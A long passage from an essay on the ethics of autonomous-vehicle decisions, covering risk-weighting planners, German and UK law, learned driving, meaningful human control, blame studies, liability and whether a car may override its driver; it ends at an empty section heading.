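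The responsibility term is the most doubtful. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly differs from one who is fleeing an attacker, and a car can't tell them apart. The formula in the 2022 version is also flawed because it divides the average-risk term by the number of people but not the responsibility term. With two people present and a discount of 0.6 for the offender, the two terms together would reward the car for raising the offender's risk, which the paper explicitly aims to prevent. Dividing both terms would solve this.

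Before scoring any paths, the planner discards those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, as long as at least one path falls within that limit. If none does, it chooses the path with the lowest risk score, regardless of comfort or progress. The lorry example had no such cap. With a suitable one, the car would never overtake the lorry on the blind bend, however long it had waited, because it could always stay behind. A "go" command could still shorten the wait on a clear road without raising the risk above the cap. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of the cap to public debate.

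Researchers tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They analysed the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner's car faced similar risks to the selfish planner's, but the risks to other people were significantly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

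The simulated injuries support this less clearly. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, and Geisslinger and colleagues point to the small number of accidents and to errors in the risk model. The lower risk figures are also partly a result of the test's design, because the planner was minimising the same quantity that the test measured. The simulation did not test the responsibility term, since the simulated road users did not react to the car. Better predictions would help, and *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on the same planner with an improved prediction network.

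### Germany's rule on human life

Germany's 2021 Act on autonomous driving, which covers Level 4 vehicles in approved areas, sets a few of these weights by law. It requires vehicles to have a system for avoiding and reducing accidents. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) quotes and translates the Act's two ethical requirements for this system. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of each, "with the protection of human life having the highest priority". If human lives are unavoidably at risk whatever the vehicle does, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

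A car that can't stop must hit a parked van rather than a pedestrian, and may not prefer a child to a pensioner. These requirements follow the code of a 2017 ethics commission, which also put preventing injury to people ahead of preventing harm to animals. In software, the first requirement resembles a ranked set of rules with protecting human life at the top. Engineers can meet much of the second by never giving the planning software an estimate of anyone's age or sex.

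Personal characteristics are harder to define. Gerdes and Thornton describe Goodall's example of a car that hits a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without, because the first is more likely to survive. Such a planner puts people at greater risk for wearing helmets. Its choice depends on something about the victim, even though a helmet isn't a trait like age. Geisslinger and colleagues take into account whether someone is riding a bicycle. This may seem similar, but they have a good reason, since an unprotected body suffers more in the same collision.

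The Act doesn't say whether a car may endanger one person to save five, because the number of people is not a personal characteristic. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* describes the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas, and Kriebitz and colleagues also find that it handles unavoidable accidents poorly. The two requirements don't apply to a car behind a lorry either, because they cover only unavoidable harm and the car can always wait.

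### Habits learned from driving data

A car can also learn when to go round a lorry from recordings of people doing it. In imitation learning, a company records what drivers see and do, and trains a neural network to predict the next few seconds of driving from the camera images. The car then follows this prediction. Although the network contains no rule about solid lines, the car stays on its side of them because most of the recorded drivers did, and it crosses in the sort of place where drivers crossed.

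A network that copies good drivers copes badly after a mistake, because good drivers are seldom halfway over a kerb and so provide few examples of how to recover. Companies therefore also use reinforcement learning, in which the network practises in simulation and is rewarded for progress and penalised for collisions. These penalties are also weighted costs, but they shape the network during training and can't be inspected in the car afterwards.

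Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from drivers' behaviour the weights that would explain it. If drivers on the clear road go round the lorry when they expect to wait more than 40 seconds, and the weights on delay and collisions are the same as before, then drivers must give crossing the line a weight of 30 rather than 50. This weight describes what drivers do, and no number of recordings can establish whether they ought to be so impatient.

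Companies can also ask people to rate alternative paths for a car. Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, released in 2025, includes such ratings for rare situations. Raters can favour behaviour that few drivers manage, such as waiting patiently behind a wobbling cyclist, but their ratings also reflect their own opinions. Corrections by a car's owner are another source of preferences, but they have different problems.

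Censi and colleagues would let software learn only lower-priority rules, such as how much clearance to leave around obstacles, from local data. Hand-written safety rules would take priority. They conclude that the car can then adapt without ever compromising safety, even if someone tampers with the data. This is too optimistic, because a car that has learned to pass cyclists with half a metre to spare breaks no collision rule until a cyclist swerves round a pothole and is hit.

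Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, raise three objections to learning correct behaviour from examples alone. Collisions are rare, so no dataset contains every situation that matters. A system that copies behaviour doesn't learn the reasons for it, and has no principle to apply in a new situation. It also can't justify its decisions to a court. Reed and colleagues instead propose "ethical goal functions", in which public authorities, after consulting citizens, define what the car should optimise.

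Simulation has weakened the first objection since 2021, because companies can generate rare events in great numbers. The third objection may still apply to newer models that produce a written explanation with each path. The model has also learned to produce these explanations, such as "slowing for the cyclist", and they may not describe what determined the path. The second objection is still strong. A network trained on thousands of examples of drivers passing parked lorries may handle the next lorry well but treat a stopped school bus the same way.

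A passenger's instruction to "go" has the least predictable effect on a car driven by a trained network. If the training data contained no such instructions, the network can't use them. If engineers include them, the network will probably learn that the car moves off after "go". To learn when to stay put, it also needs examples of drivers who were told to go and rightly didn't, which are rare in ordinary driving recordings.

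### What companies have put on the road

The industry has moved quickly towards end-to-end learning, in which one network, or several trained together, turns sensor data into a path. In early 2024, Tesla adopted it in version 12 of its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, and removed most of the hand-written driving code. Motional, which succeeded nuTonomy and grew out of the rulebook project, announced in January 2026 that it had rebuilt its software around an end-to-end model. It may well have kept some explicit rules.

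Tesla once programmed a function that let its cars roll through four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if they detected nobody else nearby. After NHTSA objected, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in February 2022 and disabled the function. A habit learned from recordings of human drivers can't be switched off this way. When Tesla was training version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, Elon Musk said that people so rarely stop completely that the company had to search its recordings for drivers who did. Choosing those recordings was an ethical decision of a sort, but it isn't written in code that a regulator could read. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into nearly 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road.

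Other companies use a doer/checker arrangement, in which explicit rules check the network's output. In December 2025, Waymo described its system as a large learned model with a separate onboard layer that validates the model's paths. NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz announced a similar pairing in January 2026, with an end-to-end model and a conventional safety system running in parallel. Mobileye, which supplies many carmakers, has published formulas for safe following distances and right of way since 2017. Cars that follow these formulas are supposed never to *cause* a collision, a requirement that Censi and colleagues can reproduce with their ranking by fault.

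Explicit ethics therefore has a small role in the cars now on the road, whose checks cover distances, speeds, collisions and traffic law. None of these companies is known to have published how its cars weigh a passenger's risk against a cyclist's, or to use a planner like that of Geisslinger and colleagues, although the code is free to download. The companies still weigh these risks, in effect, when they choose recordings, set penalties in simulation and decide the level of risk at which the checker intervenes. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that UN rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Unless the assessor checks who bears the risk, a manufacturer could meet that standard with a system whose total risk is low but falls mostly on cyclists.

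### A cyclist on an empty road

Experts don't agree on the right behaviour even in an ordinary case. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and six from industry. They showed the specialists a video of an automated car behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The passenger had an important meeting. A double yellow line forbade overtaking and no safe passing zone was in sight, but the opposite lane was empty at that moment.

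Those who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Only one, the sole specialist in the law of automated vehicles, thought it *should* stay there. Several wanted it to overtake, because staying behind can make the cyclist nervous, frustrate the car's passenger and disrupt traffic, which some thought could itself add to the risk. The researchers counted 13 kinds of reason across the interviews, including fairness, comfort, emissions and local custom.

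Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. When strictly obeying the law interferes with comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do the practical thing, as long as safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law remains the default, with limited exceptions when it conflicts with something more important. Researchers are also trying to turn such reasons into a method for evaluating candidate paths, as in *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025).

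The second guideline depends heavily on the word "fully". Overtaking on a road with no safe passing zone in view always adds some risk, so a car that followed the guideline literally would never overtake there. It needs something like the risk cap of Geisslinger and colleagues, and a penalty for delay. A car that could do 40 km/h would lose 60 seconds in about 670 metres behind a cyclist doing 20. With the weights in the lorry example, it would overtake if it predicted that the double line would continue for longer than that, and if the risk really was as low as one in 1,000.

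Five of the experts instead expected the driver to lose patience, take control and overtake. One of them thought the car would not cross the double line because its programming prohibited it, and that the driver would override it to get to work on time. The car would then cross despite the hard constraint, under the control of a driver who may have been reading her notes for the meeting a few seconds earlier. This adds the risks of a takeover to those of overtaking. A robotaxi passenger could not take control, so she would stay behind the cyclist until the double line ended or one of them turned off.

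## Must the person who answers for harm have the last word?

Suppose the driver stuck behind the cyclist loses patience, takes the wheel and hits an oncoming motorcyclist. Most people would hold her responsible, because she chose to overtake. If the car overtakes by itself and she has no way to stop it, blaming her seems unfair. But the motorcyclist is just as badly hurt, and software can't apologise, pay damages or go to prison. Many people conclude that a person must always be able to overrule the car. Their reasoning has three premises:

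1. When a car injures someone, somebody must answer for it.
2. Nobody can fairly answer for what they could not control.
3. Only people can answer, because blame and punishment mean nothing to software.

If all three are true, some person must control the car, but that person doesn't have to be sitting in it, and her control doesn't have to be an override in the last seconds before a crash. Those are extra assumptions, and they are the weakest part of the argument.

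A different argument for overrides appeals to people's freedom to make their own decisions. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, helps to show that this argument and the one from responsibility can lead to different conclusions. Automation takes decisions about speed and overtaking away from the person on board, but it also lets people who can't drive choose where to go. A blind passenger could never safely take over the car, so if responsibility required her to be able to, she would lose that freedom.

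### The case for a human override

Germany's government-appointed Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) closely linked accountability to the ability to override the car. Its rules require a clear distinction between a driverless system and one whose driver "retains accountability with the option of overruling the system". If there is a driver, it must be clear at every moment whether she or the system is responsible for control, and the car should record each handover. The driver is then accountable for the driving because she could have changed it. In a driverless vehicle, the manufacturer and operator are accountable instead.

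The commission did not want the override to be absolute. If there is no time in an emergency to hand over to the driver, the vehicle must keep enough control to reach a minimal risk condition. By the commission's logic, the driver should not be accountable for what the car does in those seconds.

In *AI4People*, a set of recommendations for the car industry, Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) make the override depend on the level of automation. Up to Level 3, the driver should be able to use it at any time. At Level 4, it should work only when it does not undermine the car's safety mechanisms, perhaps after a delay, since a sudden intervention can disrupt a manoeuvre the car has already planned. At Level 5, they consider an override unnecessary, because it would exclude people who can't drive, and those who can would be out of practice. They would also limit the override for a driver who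 has been drinking, and have the car prompt her to confirm the request first.

Lütge and colleagues agree that a car is not a moral agent and can't be accountable for an accident. They assign accountability only to people and organisations, including manufacturers, suppliers, infrastructure providers, owners and drivers. Yet they would allow a car that nobody on board can override. These positions are consistent as long as somebody outside the car can answer for the harm.

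The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain what that position would have to involve in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Campaigners and governments had already used the phrase "meaningful human control" when debating autonomous weapons, but had not agreed on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will into two conditions for machines. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own.

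The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. Software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies illustrates how a system can fail this condition. It looked for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. A car that slowed near schools only because it had learned to react to a certain kind of sign would have the same defect, since it would not slow near a school without that sign.

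The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must be able to understand both what the system can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for it. A driver with an override may satisfy this condition, but having the override is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on causes something to happen without really controlling it.

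### Does somebody always have to answer?

The Ethics Commission itself accepted that some deaths may leave nobody liable. It applied the same principle to automated driving as to airbags. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to minimise the risk.

"Answering" for a crash can mean paying for it, explaining it, preventing the next one or accepting punishment. Payment is the easiest to separate from control. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) proposes that all users of autonomous cars share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, partly based on mileage. Suppose a million cars cause 200 serious crashes a year, at an average cost of €500,000. Each user would pay €100 a year on average. This would be fair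 even if users couldn't override their cars, because they had all chosen to impose a similar risk on other people.

They reject the alternative of holding each user personally responsible for her own car's crash, because she did the same as every other user and was unlucky. This is a good objection to blaming her, though an insurer could still reasonably charge more for a car she failed to maintain.

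Companies can also prevent the next crash without first establishing who was to blame. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, a reply to the philosopher Nyholm, contrasts two crashes from 2016. Google accepted partial responsibility when its test car hit a bus. After the fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, however, Tesla emphasised that its customers had to assume "control and responsibility". Both companies promised to update their software.

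Punishment is harder to arrange collectively than compensation, and it is sometimes needed. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would keep manufacturers liable in cases like the Ford Pinto, a car sold in the 1970s whose maker, they write, knew of a major safety defect and considered it too expensive to fix. An insurance payment would not have been an adequate response. So somebody should always have to compensate the victim and investigate the crash, but punishment should follow only if somebody did wrong. The first premise is therefore true of compensation but too strong as a claim about blame.

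### A duty that nobody can perform

The premise that people should not answer for what they could not control is much harder to dispute. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to use an override to keep the driver responsible.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that users may have a duty to watch the road and intervene if doing so prevents accidents. If automation cut accidents by 15% and attentive users cut them by another 15%, users would be morally obliged to pay attention. But the duty has to be limited to dangers they could reasonably anticipate in time. As the cars improve, the remaining dangers are likely to be harder to foresee, and users may cause more crashes by intervening needlessly than they prevent.

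Paying attention also becomes harder. According to German statistics they cite, cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. Someone who travels 15,000 kilometres a year would take 97 years to cover that distance. The user of an autonomous car that was safer than average would have to watch for even longer, with nothing to do in the meantime.

If the average user has no real chance of preventing a crash, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin regard blaming her as a form of defamation. By convicting her, the state uses its authority to tell the public that her inattention caused a death, which is false if no amount of attention would have helped.

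An override can make the human operator's position worse. Drivers are slow to take over, so even a button that works instantly may be useless to her, yet it lets prosecutors and manufacturers argue that she could have acted. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) explains that the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes a disproportionate share of the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

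In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly predict her path. The backup driver had repeatedly looked away from the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver probably could have prevented the crash if she had been watching, so it was fair to hold her partly responsible. But Uber had assigned her alone to monitor a car that rarely required intervention, and had switched off its factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving.

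### Control through design

A person can control what a car does without touching it during the trip. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that a system can be under meaningful human control even if it does not always follow its user's reasons, as long as it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers or legislators.

They illustrate this with an aircraft's collision avoidance system. Pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, although they can override it. A pilot is supposed to check beforehand that the equipment will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips this check and later cannot avoid a collision, he is responsible because he skipped it. They compare him to a drunk driver, whom we blame for deciding to drink, even if he was too drunk to control the car by the time he crashed. If the pilot did check but the designers had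 made the flaw impossible to find, the designers are responsible.

For a self-driving car, the decision that matters might be an engineer's choice of penalty for crossing a solid line, a manager's approval of a software release, or an owner's decision to send the car out after being told that its sensors needed repair. These people have hours or months to think, while the driver in the red-button case has two seconds.

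In a 2020 paper, *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the theory to dual-mode vehicles, which can drive themselves or let a person drive. They arrange human reasons by how directly they bear on the car's movements. The intention to turn the wheel now bears on them most directly, a plan to get home for dinner less directly, and a society's interest in safe roads less directly still. They think the more distant reasons matter to control too, whereas engineers usually think of control as a close connection between the driver's immediate input and the car's response. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* similarly describes control as the degree to which a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals.

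A driver might jerk the wheel because a wasp has landed on her hand. A car that swerved in response would follow her movement but not her wish to get home alive. If control is judged by deeper reasons like that wish, a car that dampened the jerk would be under better human control than one that swerved.

This is a persuasive account of the wasp, but manufacturers could easily abuse it. A company could defend almost any refusal by claiming that the car was serving the driver's deeper reasons, or society's. The theory offers limited protection against this, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count and accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals. If a passenger wants to cross a double line and the legislature does not want her to, we need a separate argument to decide whose reasons should prevail.

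Control through design is also less convincing when the car has learned to drive from recordings. An engineer who writes a limit on crossing solid lines knows what she has decided, but one who selects a million clips of human driving may not know that the network has learned to pass cyclists closely on wet roads. If nobody was in a position to discover this habit, the tracing condition fails, and the company can't truthfully claim that somebody was in control, although it can still pay compensation.

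An override solves that problem only if the person using it can recognise the network's bad habit in time. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the usual obstacles for human operators, who may have too little information and time and tend to accept what the machine proposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that involving a person does not make that person effective, especially if the system is much faster. If the habit is passing with too small a gap, testing the network for it before release would be a better remedy.

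The responsibility argument therefore supports the conclusion that whoever controls a decision should answer for it. If a manufacturer gives its software the last word, the manufacturer should answer for what the software decides. The person in the car needs the last word only if we insist on holding her responsible, so the argument does not show, as its defenders usually claim, that she must have it.

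### From philosophy to engineering

In his Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) tries to turn the theory into something engineers can build and test. The dissertation includes the interviews about the car behind the cyclist. He then translates people's reasons into mathematical functions and adds a supervisory layer that works alongside the existing planning and control software to evaluate the car's behaviour, so engineers would not have to design a new controller.

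In the overtaking example, the software scores each candidate path by how well it serves each person's reasons. It combines the scores using adjustable weights, and a balance function discourages paths that disregard someone entirely. Suppose one path scores 9 out of 10 for the passenger and 1 for the cyclist, while another scores 5 for each. The averages are equal, but a balance function would favour the second. This makes tracking more concrete, but someone still has to choose the weights, and a small change in them can switch the car from waiting to overtaking.

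Testing whether people really have control is harder. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports a simulator experiment in which participants steered manually and with two kinds of automation. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both acted on the steering wheel. In traded control, the driver took full control by applying more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel, and the automation regained control only after the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible.

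Suryana concludes from the simulator work that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking but aren't enough on their own to infer tracing. After a crash, for instance, the car's records may show that the driver pulled against the automation for half a second, but not whether she understood what it was doing or realised that she was now in charge.

Dutch dissertations come with a list of short propositions that the candidate must be ready to defend. One of Suryana's propositions is that an operator will go on feeling responsible during automated driving only if she continuously perceives the situation as potentially hazardous. If he is right, a smooth and reliable car will weaken the sense of responsibility that the override is meant to preserve. A manufacturer could counter this by making the ride feel dangerous, but few people would buy such a car. Another proposition is that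 nobody will ever hear a system described as "fully under meaningful human control". That is plausible if control comes in degrees, but an approval authority still has to decide how much control is enough.

### Whom people blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) examines how people assign blame when a human and a car share the driving. Americans read short stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to monitor the first and correct mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

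In the stories about a wrong override, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered into the pedestrian. In the stories about a missed override, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. The 786 participants in the first study rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the table gives the average of the two ratings.

| What happened | Human's rating | Car's rating |
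|---|---|---|
| The car was driving and the human overrode it wrongly | 87 | 16 |
| The human was driving and the car overrode her wrongly | 19 | 84 |
| The car was driving and the human failed to override it | 73 | 57 |
| The human was driving and the car failed to override her | 78 | 53 |

Participants blamed the human and the car about equally for the same mistake when only one of them made it. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, whichever was driving. In a car with two machine drivers, each machine scored about 68 for blame, so sharing the job with a human reduced a machine's score by 11 to 15 points. Participants had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so perceived ability did not explain the difference in blame.

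A second study, with 779 participants, included fully automated cars. When such a car failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants still gave the person inside, who had no part in the driving, a rating of 33. Many people evidently assign some responsibility to a person who has no control, perhaps because the passenger chose to use the car.

The published version, by Awad and Levine (2020), added two studies of missed overrides in which participants read realistic newspaper articles. The human's extra blame was about 17 points in the first two studies, but fell to 11 points among 375 readers of the articles and to 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. That last difference was still statistically significant, and it went in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups. Awad and Levine recommend federal safety rules because they conclude that juries will be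 too lenient with manufacturers. A difference of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale is weak support for that conclusion, though there are better reasons for such rules.

The ratings also suggest that manufacturers have an awkward incentive to defer to the driver even when the car is slightly more likely to be right. A car that overrides its driver wrongly gets 84 points of blame, while one that wrongly leaves her alone gets 53. A manufacturer that wanted only to minimise blame would let the car overrule the driver when it was more than 61% sure of being right, since 84 × 0.39 is about the same as 53 × 0.61, whereas the threshold for minimising deaths alone would be 50%. Manufacturers don't calculate it this way, but they may well prefer to leave the last word with the driver for reasons that have little to do with her safety or freedom.

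Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers and colleagues found that participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made her less able to prevent the crash. This is an example of the moral crumple zone, and a reason not to use public opinion to decide what is fair.

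Liu and Du found the opposite bias the same year, in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*. In four experiments with 1,045 participants, people judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human caused an equivalent one, and they blamed the automation and its creators more. The results may be compatible, since Liu and Du compared crashes where only one party was at fault, and the earlier studies found extra blame for the human when both had failed. But the earlier studies found hardly any difference between human and machine when only one was at fault, so the pattern is not stable enough to base a law on.

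*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* summarises research suggesting that people hold humans less responsible as automation increases, partly because humans seem to have less control. Even at high levels of automation, people still hold humans partly responsible. The paper also describes a study that found people assign more responsibility to manufacturers and the government when an autonomous vehicle causes a crash than when a human driver does.

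### Who is liable after an override

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to divide responsibility clearly between a company and the person who could take control of the car. The company, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how the car drives itself. The person, called the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while she isn't controlling it. She loses this immunity when she takes control or fails to respond to a takeover request within the time allowed. The government has been aiming to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

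Compensation is handled separately, under a 2018 Act. If the car caused the accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. But the insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it was not appropriate. This rule is a legal version of tracing, because it links the accident to a mistake she made before the car took over.

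The British rule is fair to someone who lets the car drive, as the law allows. It is less fair to someone who grabs the wheel two seconds before a crash that the car was about to cause, because she then becomes the driver. A court can consider the emergency when it decides whether she drove as a competent and careful driver would. But she might have been safer from prosecution if she had done nothing, which is a bad incentive if she was right about the danger.

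In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, must compensate victims regardless of fault. Liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €5 million in an ordinary crash and €10 million if the automated function caused the damage. The driver must also pay unless she can show she was not at fault, and at Level 3 the person who switched on the system still counts as the driver. She has a good defence if the system was driving and she was entitled to look away, but if she overrode it, the court will judge her own driving.

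German law also requires the car to record when control passes between the driver and the system, when the system requests a takeover and when it has a fault. These records help establish whether the driver or the system was steering, as the Ethics Commission wanted. For Level 4 vehicles without a driver, the keeper must provide a technical supervisor, a person who need not be on board but can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres that it proposes.

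An American jury can divide responsibility for a single override between the driver and the manufacturer. In April 2019, a man driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and reached down for it while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned him 67% of the responsibility and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

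The driver's larger share fits the pattern that Awad and Levine found when both human and machine fail, but the $200 million in punitive damages does not suggest that the jury was lenient toward the manufacturer. The verdict also shows why an override should not automatically end a company's liability. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. If a company's design makes a careless override more likely, it is reasonable to make the company pay part of the damages. Dividing responsibility this way is less predictable than the British line, but it can take account of what the driver and the company each did before the driver pressed the pedal.

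### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act superficially resembles a legal version of the responsibility argument. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

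The human oversight rule in Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars approved under EU vehicle law. The Act leaves these cars under their own safety legislation and only requires the European Commission to take the oversight requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Any duty to fit a robotaxi with a stop button therefore has to come from the vehicle regulations or national law.

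Even if the rule did apply directly, it would not require a steering wheel for the passenger. A halt in a safe state is closer to Waymo's pull-over button than to a sudden return of control. The Act also ties the form of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In a robotaxi, those people would be the company's staff, not the passenger.

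## May the vehicle overrule its driver?

A car refuses a command when it stays behind a parked van after its passenger has pressed "go". It carries on as before, and the passenger can ask again, call the company or get out. Braking while the driver is pressing the accelerator goes further, because this intervention takes control from someone who is already driving and makes the car move in a way the driver did not choose and may not expect.

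Intervening also requires better information than refusing. To refuse, the software only has to establish that a manoeuvre is too risky, but to intervene it has to establish that the driver is heading for danger, that she is not about to correct the mistake herself, and that it has a safer course available. The red-button puzzle falls between the two, since the driver is asking for control that the car still has.

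### Competence and other people's safety

According to the argument from competence, whichever of the driver and the software can handle an emergency better should handle it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, and the brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s². A driver who needs one second to react travels 14 metres before she brakes, and hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. Software that reacts in 0.2 seconds stops the car after 15 metres. Times Higher Education's *Kant is my co-driver* notes that many people instinctively want to override the computer when a crash is imminent, which is when panicking humans do worst.

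Being better at a task doesn't by itself entitle anyone to take it over. A neighbour who cooks better than you, for example, may not take over your cooking. Driving is different because it endangers people outside the car, such as pedestrians, who never agreed to the driver's choice to drive by hand.

In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, the philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) draw a much more radical conclusion from this. They argue that selling driverless cars is unethical as long as the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and that driving by hand should be illegal once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties. People arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but their right to endanger others without consent is much weaker, as public support for laws against drink-driving suggests. Someone who takes the wheel from a safer machine, whom Sparrow and Howard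 call "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", adds a risk that the trip did not require.

Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to push the law in this direction. An injured person might sue a driver for negligently choosing to drive by hand, or a manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel. Insurance would also cost more for people who insisted on driving. They accept that a complete ban could not happen immediately, because owners keep their cars for about ten years and some enjoy driving. They think governments are more likely to start by requiring new cars to drive themselves, with no manual option, or by forbidding people to drive by hand if their car can drive itself.

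One difficulty is that societies already tolerate avoidable risks. Lower speed limits would save lives, and few voters demand devices that stop cars from speeding. Sparrow and Howard reply that drivers see a speed limiter as a restriction, whereas a driverless car frees them from a chore, so the public will have less sympathy for people who refuse one. This may predict public opinion correctly, but it doesn't explain why one avoidable risk is wrong and the other acceptable.

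Their argument is also about who should drive at all, not who should prevail when the driver and the vehicle disagree at 50 km/h. A ban applies to everyone and people know about it in advance, while an intervention leaves the driver free nearly all the time but requires the software to be right about a particular street at a particular moment. A person could support either one without the other.

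### Who is right on this occasion?

A car can be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers, because a small number of reckless people cause a large share of fatal crashes. Suppose 90 out of 100 drivers have one crash each per million kilometres and the other ten have ten each. The average is 1.9 crashes, so a car that has 1.5 is safer than average. But a careful driver who handed control to it would increase the risk to pedestrians by half.

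Sparrow and Howard acknowledge this problem. They reply that engineers who can build a car that drives better than the average person will soon be able to build one that drives better than the best, and that governments should reduce total deaths in the meantime. The second reply makes sense for a general law, since a government can't easily separate careful drivers from reckless ones. It is less convincing when a car overrides its driver, because the car can measure how that driver brakes and steers.

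Even a car with a much better record than its driver may be wrong when the two disagree. Suppose that over a million kilometres the driver overlooks 10 real dangers that the car detects, and the car reports 30 dangers that don't exist. When the car is about to brake and the driver isn't, the car is right only one time in four.

A car should probably brake against its driver's wishes even if most of its interventions are needless. Suppose it intervenes 40 times, 10 times for dangers the driver overlooked and 30 times needlessly. If half the overlooked dangers would end in a crash, and one needless stop in 100 causes a rear-end collision, braking prevents five crashes and causes an average of 0.3. If the car swerves instead, and one needless swerve in five hits something, it prevents five crashes and causes six. The case for letting a car override its driver is therefore much stronger for braking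 than for steering, and an overall crash rate would not show the difference.

Personal freedom is also a stronger objection to some interventions than to others. Sparrow and Howard recognise that many people express themselves through driving, but two seconds of emergency braking hardly affects that. The loss of freedom is more serious when the driver is acting on information the car lacks. For example, she may be accelerating towards a narrow gap because she has seen that the lorry behind her can't stop.

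### A program that scores "right" and "good"

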